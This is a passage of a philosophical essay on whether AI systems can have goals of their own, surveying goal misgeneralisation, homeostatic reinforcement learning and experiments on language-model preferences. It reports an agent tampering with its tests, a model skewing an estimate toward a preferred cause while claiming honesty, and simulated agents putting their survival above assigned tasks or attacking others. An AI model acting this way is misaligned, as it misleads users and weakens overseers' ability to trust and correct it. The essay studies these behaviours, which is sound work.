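Fourie could give a better reply, which is that a guide dog without its job is still a dog, with a dog's nature, whereas an AI system without its job is only silicon. But Fourie also describes AI systems as layered, with chips as the material for a computer, the computer for a trained model, and the model for a service that a company sells. If the company closes the service, a trained model with settled tendencies remains, and someone else could build another service from it. The two sides disagree about whether any of those tendencies amounts to an end.

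Dinner may be a guide dog's own goal because eating counts as success for the dog without anyone intending it to. If the handler dies and nobody works the dog again, guiding is no longer the dog's purpose, but it wants its dinner as much as before. This explanation is more promising than the idea that dinner is the dog's own goal because it is good for the dog, since dogs also want chocolate, which poisons them.

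A software agent may also carry on after its user dies, but so will an alarm clock, which is still doing what its owner set it to do. The dog must therefore differ in some way beyond carrying on. Defenders of organisational closure will say the difference is that the dog's body needs the food. Shea denies that a system's own purposes must be organic, which is compatible with this answer, since closure could in principle occur in a machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that the goals of today's machines, like their repair, remain "predominantly externally anchored", which makes this a matter of degree.

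### Goals that nobody intended

If makers impose all of an AI system's goals, goals that no maker intended need explaining. In a well-known example published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the course, clearing the obstacles as well as ever. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

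Fourie explains unintended goals in two ways. Some follow from what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning that a given end requires certain things, as a house requires bricks or something like them. If training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce where the system works, gathering resources may become necessary even though no designer mentioned it. Other unintended goals are accidents, as when a man in Aristotle's example goes to market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that developers should manage such goals, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

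People may also impose several goals on one system, and these can conflict. A software agent that tampers with its tests is disobeying its user, but the goal of passing them still came from outside the system. Many alarming goals are probably like this, which supports the claim that unwanted goals can still be imposed ones.

The coin case is harder to explain away. During training, the agent had to run to the end to get the coin, and moving the coin was, from the agent's side, an accident. This explains how the behaviour arose, but not who imposed the goal of reaching the end. If only people's intentions can impose a purpose, nobody imposed this one. But if training can impose purposes that no one intended, then natural selection presumably imposed thirst on animals, and thirst is as clear an example as any of an animal's own purpose.

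Even if the goal arose by accident, it could still be the agent's own, since thirst also began with mutations that nobody planned. Cochrane's football comparison fits the case only up to a point. The agent is like a player who keeps beating defenders after the ball has gone the other way, which Cochrane would call mere activity, but the agent's activity shows both persistence and plasticity.

Deployment functions do not handle this case any better. The agent has malfunctioned by its designers' standard, which is useful to know. But if some part of the network detects the end of the course, that part no longer helps the agent collect coins once the coin has moved, so it is unclear what deployment function it still has. Anyone predicting where the agent will run still needs to know about that part.

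The claim that every goal of an AI system is imposed therefore looks false. Shea's claim is different and still stands, because a goal that nobody imposed needn't be the system's own. Nobody chose where a river bends, but the bend isn't the river's purpose. The agent that runs past the coin is directed towards a goal that is nobody else's, but a further argument would be needed to show that the goal is the agent's own, in the way that getting dinner is the dog's own goal.

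### New goals out of old ones

One such argument could start from how a goal develops. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature sets the initial goals of every system that runs by itself, including guide dogs, wolves and Mars rovers. Agents differ from other such systems in that they form new goals while pursuing the ones they were given.

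Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone to get food. It may then try to crack open any object it finds, including kinds it never saw another monkey open. Similarly, some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, and they might then go looking for those fish. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call such behavior authentic because it depends on what the individual animal has lived through. They don't think single-celled organisms are authentic, since a cell's reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of cell it is. They are therefore distinguishing some living things from others, whereas Shea distinguishes living agents from machines.

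In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that systems built on language models fell short of their model of an agent. Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, had a fixed set of four tools and kept no memories from one experiment to the next. They were more impressed by Smallville, a simulated town whose characters ran on ChatGPT and stored what happened to them. Smallville's makers prompted one character, Isabella Rodriguez, to hold a Valentine's party. The character invited nine others, three of them passed the invitation on, and the characters that accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model, at least inside the simulation, and that a system with Smallville's memory and an expandable version of Coscientist's tools might fit it in the real world. Software agents now often keep notes between jobs and write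 tools for themselves, so this combination is no longer unusual.

Forming new goals isn't enough for an animal to have goals of its own, because many new goals are sub-goals of old ones. An octopus looking for its hunting partners is still looking for food. The monkey is a better example if it keeps cracking things that have never had anything edible inside. A new goal starts to look like the animal's own when it directs behaviour without relying on the goal it grew out of.

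By that test the agent in the video game does rather well, since it kept running to the end when the coin was no longer there. But a monkey that keeps hurting its fingers and finding nothing will probably stop, because its experience can still change its new goal, whereas the agent will keep running past coins once its developers have frozen its weights. This difference comes from the decision to stop training, and a machine that kept learning wouldn't differ from the monkey in this way.

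### An agent that picks its own objective

In all these cases, somebody or something supplied the first objective. The psychologist Samuel Gershman asks where objectives come from and whether a machine could generate them. In *Subjective functions* (2025), he proposes a rule by which an agent chooses what to pursue based on its own state of knowledge.

The agent can adopt any of a range of goals, and it rewards itself with 1 for reaching the one it has adopted and 0 otherwise. The value of a goal, V, is the reward the agent can really expect from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent doesn't know V, but it has an estimate, V̂. At each step it can compare what happened with what it expected:

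δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The symbols R, γ, s and s′ mean what they did in the rule for Q-learning. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected. Gershman's agent chooses the goal that promises the largest discounted sum of these surprises, U. Each step's estimate of the next situation cancels against the following step's estimate of the same situation, so as long as the estimates hold still, only the starting one is left:

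U = V − V̂

In other words, the agent goes for whatever it is most underestimating. A robot in a playroom might face these choices:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Average of V and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the doorbell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Touch the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximised only V would press the doorbell all day. One that maximises U stacks blocks until its estimate matches its ability, then switches to another task. It ignores the ceiling because it can't reach it and its estimate already reflects that. Gershman also describes a mixture of V and U, shown in the last column. A robot that maximises the mixture also stacks blocks, but once it has learned that they are worth 0.6, their score drops to 0.30 and it goes back to the doorbell.

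The rule stops an agent that sets its own rewards from cheating by declaring everything rewarding, because the agent would soon come to expect those rewards and no longer be surprised by them. A more awkward problem is that the agent doesn't know V. If it did, it would already have corrected V̂. It has to guess where it will do better than it thinks, perhaps from the kinds of goal that have surprised it before. Gershman admits that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm.

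People seem to choose goals in a similar way. In one experiment, pencils were attached to a wall, some within reach of four- and five-year-old children and some that they had to jump for. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. Adults behave similarly. For example, by 2014 Bruce Masters had set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

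Jaeger would not accept the playroom robot as a counterexample. He allows that an algorithm may select among objectives without human help, but holds that its goals still ultimately come from outside, in this case from the programmer who wrote the rule about surprise. Gershman's mathematics gives this some support, because such an agent can always be redescribed as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward, provided that its own condition counts as part of its situation. Under that description, the robot has always had the same goal, which it didn't choose.

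Children, like machines, don't choose the rules they use to pick their goals. A child doesn't decide to get bored with easy tasks, for example. If a goal is imposed whenever the rule for choosing it came from elsewhere, then no child has a goal of its own, and the distinction Jaeger wants to draw between people and machines disappears.

If a programmer wants a versatile robot and the robot chooses to build a tower of blocks, the tower is the robot's own goal, and the robot fails at it when the tower falls over. The programmer may never have thought of blocks. Building the tower may be a means to versatility for the programmer, but it isn't for the robot. Similarly, a father may send his daughter outside to play because exercise is good for her, but the game she invents is her own.

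In one sense, a working version of this mechanism would be enough, because it would give a system particular goals that aren't anybody else's. But the robot drops each goal as soon as the goal stops being surprising, and so far nothing else in the robot depends on whether the tower stands. The girl in the garden also gets cold and hungry and has to decide when the game is worth it. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea counts weighing goals against one another in a fairly stable way as part of being an agent, and a preference for surprise does little to provide that.

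Shea thinks developers can choose to build more and more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purpose. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil likewise ask whether it would be wiser to stop at systems that merely run by themselves, with fail-safes in place. But developers may not face such a clear choice. Researchers already add rewards for surprise to reinforcement learning because these make systems explore, and a laboratory trying only to build a system that learns faster could go some way towards building machines with purposes of their own.

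## Needs, priorities and trade-offs in machines

A girl who stops playing in the garden because she is cold gives up one thing she wants for another. A trade-off like this is better evidence of wanting than words are, because she can say she wants something without giving anything up. How much she will put up with also depends on her condition, so she might have played until dark on a mild day or after a bigger lunch.

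Biologists use trade-offs to study animals that can't talk. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and reported in 2009 that the crabs were less likely to leave if the shell was a kind they preferred. A simple reflex would have made them leave either kind of shell.

A thermostat can't make trade-offs because it controls only one thing. To make trade-offs, a system needs a functional priority, which is a lasting internal ordering that leads it to give up one thing for another, whether or not it feels anything.

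### Reward as relief from need

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the state of an animal's body instead. The body has to keep several variables near a set point, such as its temperature and its levels of water and sugar. The animal's drive, D, is its overall distance from those set points:

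D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the present level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that control how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the drop in drive that it causes.

The arithmetic is easiest when n is 2 and m is 1, which makes drive the sum of the squared distances. Suppose an animal's set points for water and food are both 10, and it can either drink two units of water or eat two units of food.

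| Water | Food | Drive | Reward for drinking | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

When the animal's water is at 4, drinking raises it to 6, so the squared distance from the target of 10 falls from 36 to 16 and the reward is 20. Eating raises its food from 8 to 10, so the squared distance falls from 4 to 0 and the reward is only 4. When its water is at 9, drinking takes it to 11, which is just as far from 10, so the reward is 0. The animal now prefers to eat, although the water and food on offer haven't changed. If its water were already at 10, drinking would be a punishment of 4.

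In this example, eating is worth 4 however thirsty the animal is, but real needs interfere with one another. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin model this interference by making n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, eating is worth only 0.2 to the very thirsty animal but 3.1 to the slightly thirsty one.

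They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward will keep its body as stable as it can. The proof is short if time passes in steps. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁ the drive after one step, and let γ discount later rewards, as in Q-learning. The discounted rewards then add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by lowering its drive quickly and keeping it low. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The animal would then have no reason to avoid nearly dying of thirst along the way, as long as it drank in the end.

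The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that were rewarded for reducing drive, and these agents learned the same response.

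What an animal finds rewarding can differ from what it needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the reward depends on how far the animal estimates its drive will drop, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. That would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. The theory can therefore allow for an animal wanting things that don't benefit it, as long as they taste like things that usually do.

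### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own internal state, as animals do, with self-preservation as an overarching goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot does not need feelings while people keep it charged and in working order. They would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and repair it. Such a robot would discover its basic goals by trying to stay intact. To make it safe, they would link its feelings to those of others, which they call empathy.

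Man and Damasio also expected vulnerability to make machines more intelligent, because they think advanced thought grew out of the problem of staying alive. That expectation now looks doubtful, as does Jaeger's prediction about ill-defined problems, given what language models can do without bodies to protect.

Machines can make trade-offs without a soft body. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues reported training neural networks to control simulated bodies, using the drop in drive as the reward. The trained agents adjusted their behavior to their internal state, and this reward worked better than the other homeostatic rewards the researchers tried. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to how agents feed over longer periods.

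The "body" in such a simulation is only a set of numbers in a computer's memory, but it affects the agent's behavior. A low water level changes what the agent does, drinking raises the level, and the higher level changes what the agent does next. This is enough for a functional priority that depends on the agent's condition, though it is not evidence of feeling. The programmer chose the set points, but that does not by itself prevent the priority from being the agent's own, just as the guide dog's hunger is its own even though breeders probably altered its appetite.

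### Points against pain

Language models have no water level to maintain, so researchers who test them for trade-offs usually describe the stakes in words. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts the animal experiments into a simple game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt instructs it to maximise points. In one version, the researchers also tell the model that choosing 3 will bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another, they tell it that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times on each of nine models.

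With no pain or pleasure at stake, all nine models always chose 3, the option worth the most points. When 3 carried pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ kept choosing it while the pain was mild, then mostly switched once the pain rating passed a threshold. Each extra point of pain cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 to about 6 per cent of what they had been. GPT-4o also gave up points for enough pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain. The results were less consistent when the prompt described pain in words instead of numbers. Command R+ gave up points to avoid intense pain, but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

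These models are now old, but the problem with the design remains. Unlike a hermit crab, a language model has learned from countless accounts of people who accept slight pain for a reward but refuse severe pain, so it could produce the same pattern just by knowing what people do. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge this and don't offer the game as a test of sentience. They conclude only that some models represent the motivating force of pain and pleasure in fine detail.

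The game also differs from the thirsty animal's choice in its consequences. The animal drinks and is then less thirsty. When the model answers "3", no pain follows, the points have no effect on it, and the run ends, so the outcome can't affect any later choice.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tries to avoid human examples by using trade-offs that only an AI system would face. On its account, a model that cares about its own welfare should have coherent preferences about what happens to it, and its trade-offs should depend on how severe the consequences are. These criteria are reasonable, but the scenarios can't completely rule out copying, because people have also written a great deal about what machines might want.

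### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences across a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then looked for a single set of scores that would account for a model's answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

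P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

No set of scores would fit haphazard answers well. The fit improved with the size of the model, and the largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. They can't have been this consistent by remembering earlier answers, because the researchers sampled each answer independently. The researchers could also estimate the scores from the models' internal activity. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

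The scores imply rates of exchange. For lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3a, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method they calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If someone asks it outright, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

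The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. This stops a habit of choosing the first option from distorting the ranking. But a model that always chooses the first option then appears indifferent between the two outcomes, even though it may not have compared them.

A consistent ranking also isn't enough for wanting, because a functional priority has to make the system give something up. A hotel guide, for example, can rank a thousand hotels consistently without wanting to stay in any of them.

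### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They first obtained rankings from seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese as competition entries. The models were told that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without knowing the promised outcomes.

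| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Chance would give 50 per cent, so the models' own rankings made no detectable difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no outcome attached. Telling the models to try harder did improve their entries, so they could have done better.

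Readers of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, objected that the models may have realised the competition was fake, and that nobody had given people the same test. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work even though the prompts were of the same kind. This answers the first objection well, but it also shows that the stakes sometimes do matter. A model that writes a worse essay when winning would fund bioweapons has given up quality to avoid helping, perhaps because its training discouraged helping with harm.

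Another possible explanation for the lack of any difference between high- and low-ranked outcomes is that developers try to make models behave much like conscientious translators, who do equally good work whether or not they like the client and make a special effort when asked. The experiment shows that these rankings didn't act as incentives in writing tasks, but it doesn't show that the models have no desires.

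Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested several frontier models and found that preferences affected their answers. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user adds that the estimate will settle a bet, which sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models' estimates shifted somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and repeatedly revised its figure until it reached 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. The model gave up some of the accuracy the user had asked for in order to send the money to the good cause.

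Betley and colleagues also ran a small exploratory test of effort. They told models to send a little bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts. The models tended to try more often for recipients they had separately said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini could choose the recipient, it kept trying in 68 per cent of runs until the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. The test used only about fifteen recipients, and other explanations are possible. A model might guess that a user cares more about a gift to charity than a payment to a coffee fund.

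Both sets of results may be right. The pandas had nothing to do with the essay, whereas the donation depended directly on the number the model gave, and the transfer was the task itself. Models may act on a preference more readily when the preferred outcome is part of the task than when it is a reward for doing something else. The difference could also come from the models. Running the writing competition on stronger models would help separate the two explanations.

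### Hunger in a simulated world

In a simulated world, a model's choices can have lasting consequences. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take theirs. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive. An agent that finds energy has a higher energy figure in its next prompt, so the outcome of one choice becomes part of the input to the next.

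In one test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route led through deadly poison, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four models, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami infer that some agents put their own survival above the task. But they warned in the prompt that any agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", and even the fully compliant models got only about 7 steps north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to set out, whether or not it valued its own survival. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before dying.

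In another test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent. Adding a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind, in which case GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one.

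Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks came from a real survival instinct, which the mention of a game switched off. The agent may instead have been playing whatever part the prompt suggested. Its energy was 20 in both versions, so any need it had was the same. But a person who learned that a danger wasn't real would also stop fighting, so the change in behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right.

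### The same choice in different words

A thirsty animal's choice between food and water should depend on its thirst, not on how the experimenter labels the bowls. Wording has large effects on language models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure, such as buying a special treat, as when the cue was practical. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2025), Cook, Modig and colleagues report that most models favour equal splits when they divide money with someone, but that hiding the social setting reliably moved the models towards taking more for themselves.

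Preferences measured in one kind of test also predict choices in another only imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from direct questions, then uses them to predict choices in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent errors were in predicting how much money the model itself would end up with.

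Sensitivity to wording does not show that models have no preferences, because wording affects people too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between the same two medical programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. The relevant measure is how much of a preference remains when the wording changes.

A small study, *Do LLMs have stable preferences?*, had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between tasks such as writing a poem, designing a water filter and planning a pandemic, either in free text or in a fixed format. In both formats, each model rated the same tasks above doing nothing and the same tasks below it, but the size of the ratings sometimes changed a great deal. The rating for two tasks in a row was roughly the sum of their separate ratings, though with clear exceptions.

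These models therefore seem to have steady likes and dislikes, but how much they value one thing relative to another seems to vary. This seriously weakens the evidence about trade-offs, which are supposed to measure that relative value. It is also a reason to be wary of figures like ten American lives for one Japanese life, which could change considerably if researchers posed the choices differently.

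### Some unity of purpose

A system could make each of its trade-offs sensibly and still make no progress, because its later choices undo its earlier ones. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he holds back at first and gorges himself ten minutes later, he has gone hungry for a while and lost their respect anyway. Shea argues that an account of what makes an AI system an agent should include mechanisms that prevent it from undermining its own choices in this way.

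Shea thinks many theories of agency leave out the requirement of unity. If a theory attributes goals to a system on the basis of its behaviour, some unity follows automatically, because a system that kept undoing its own work would show no clear pattern of goals. But on theories that require real representations of goals inside the system, a system could have many goals and excellent means of pursuing each, and still undermine at one moment what it had achieved at another. Shea points out that this danger grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. He treats unity as a matter of degree, since people often act incoherently too.

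Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal is unified by design, because every need counts towards a single drive. Language models are less consistently unified. Mazeika and colleagues found a surprisingly unified ranking, but in Zhou and Ackerman's competition it had no effect on how well the models wrote. In the giraffe example, the model's stated aim was an honest estimate, but it distorted the estimate in pursuit of a good donation. People do the same when they add up their own expenses, so this hardly disqualifies the model as an agent, but it is a flaw by Shea's standard.

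A system's purposes can be unified without being its own. An office climate system can consistently weigh temperature against humidity and the electricity bill, but all three concerns belong to the people who run the building. Trade-offs can show that a system has priorities and how far those priorities depend on its present condition.

Researchers could test this in software agents without mentioning pain or death. They could give an agent a long task and a fixed allowance of computing time that actually runs down, and let it use some of that time to check its work. They would vary the true allowance and the wording of the prompt separately. If the agent spent less time on checks as its allowance shrank, regardless of the wording, it would have a priority that depended on its condition, much as the animal's choice depends on its water level. If the time it spent on checks followed the wording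 instead, the better explanation would be that it was responding to a description of scarcity.

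## Whether behaviour and present structure are enough

The test with computing time measures only what an agent does when its conditions change. The researchers wouldn't need to know how the agent came about or whether it keeps itself going. Some philosophers think that facts like how an agent responds to such changes are all there is to having a goal. If they are right, Swampman wants his first drink, and a language model may want things too.

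### The intentional stance

In a 1971 article, Dennett considered how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. They could trace the currents through its circuits or work out its move from its program, but either would take far too long. It is much quicker to suppose that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick the best move it can find. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He came to hold that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires.

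This is the best-known form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them. Davidson was an interpretationist too, though he denied that Swampman's words would mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set out three tests of whether beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well:

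- accuracy, meaning that the predictions mostly come true
- power, meaning that the explanation makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances
- tractability, meaning that the predictions are easy to work out

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts almost nothing, because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. If we know that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will go to a café, that she won't want more after several cups, and that she may well want some tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

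By these tests, a thermostat probably has no desires. Describing it as wanting the room at 20 degrees is accurate, but describing its metal strip as bending when the room cools is just as easy, and also predicts what will happen if the strip rusts. Dennett was more willing to attribute desires to thermostats and saw no sharp line between them and people.

Interpretationism explains how people could know what their neighbours wanted long before anyone knew what brains did. It also allows that aliens could have goals if they behaved much as people do, even if their insides were quite different.

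### Language models as believers

Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, then asking it to describe Lu. The model might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its training and weights fully explain this answer, but nobody could predict it from them. It is much easier to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can suppose that it believes this and predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself about everything, nobody could predict its answers by supposing that it had beliefs, and an interpretationist would deny that it believed anything.

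Much simpler programs that choose each word based on the previous two or three don't qualify, because anyone can see directly why they produced a particular word.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the objection that one could in principle explain everything an AI system does without mentioning beliefs or desires. It replies that people can understand explanations that do mention them, and that these explanations offer reasons and generalisations. It also warns that psychological principles that hold for people may not hold for an AI system. For example, a model could want to finish a task without getting bored with it.

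Lederman and Mahowald's second argument concerns new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and describe that person truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, helped lead the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduces it intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could be the developers', the user's or the reader's, and find problems with each. For instance, if a random process had produced the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They take this as some evidence that language models have intentions.

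Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also connect meaning with intention, but they argue in the opposite direction. They hold that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so the words mean nothing. The example of Marion Starlight is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts that models intend anything.

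These examples are also better evidence about belief than about desire. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, for interpretationists, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. On this view, a model must act to have either. They think producing text can count as acting, since a person who could only exchange text would still have beliefs and desires.

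The case for goals is stronger for software agents than for chatbots, because agents divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user supplies the agent's goal, the agent begins each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training has given it a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

The first two are not serious problems for an interpretationist, since an employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her, and a man with severe amnesia can want his lunch. The patchwork matters more, because a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they suggest is that each session produces a new agent, so that a model writing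 poetry on Monday and playing chess on Tuesday is two agents with different desires. This keeps the explanation accurate but makes it less powerful, since knowing what Monday's agent wanted would then be little help in working out what Tuesday's agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires.

### A giant list of replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person for the whole hour, but only by looking up its replies, and any intelligence they show would belong to the programmers.

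Nobody could build the machine. If a conversation had 100 turns and only ten sensible remarks were possible at each, its list would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But this doesn't answer the objection, just as it doesn't help to point out that lightning never makes people. Interpretationism is a claim about what having beliefs and desires consists in, and the machine seems to behave exactly like something that has them.

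Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, a real program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. They say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, it would have no beliefs, because we can predict its mistakes by treating it as a lookup table but not by treating it as a believer. This argument works for ELIZA, but Block's machine makes no such mistakes. It is also no easier to predict from its workings, since one would need the whole list. The machine therefore passes all three tests, and an interpretationist has to accept that it has beliefs and desires or add a requirement about what goes on inside.

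Adding a requirement is more plausible, but the requirement could be weak or strong. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a weaker one, narrow dispositionalism, which defines beliefs and desires by how a system tends to think as well as how it tends to behave. On this theory, language models working as agents can have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalists, who use scientific psychology to define these states, may disagree because the agents are so unlike people inside. Block's machine seems to fail even the weaker requirement, since it never makes inferences.

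Some sceptics think language models are much like Block's machine, with memorised text in place of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein cite two experiments against this. In one, a small network learned clock arithmetic. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as a memoriser would. After about 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method, and it then lost the part that had memorised the answers. In the other, researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from Othello-GPT's training games, and the model handled games that began with that move just as well. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a less favourable suggestion, that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. That would put it between a list and a good player, but much closer to the player.

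Adding a requirement about inner structure means giving up pure interpretationism. But the requirement concerns only how the system works now, so it doesn't make goals depend on a history of selection or on self-maintenance.

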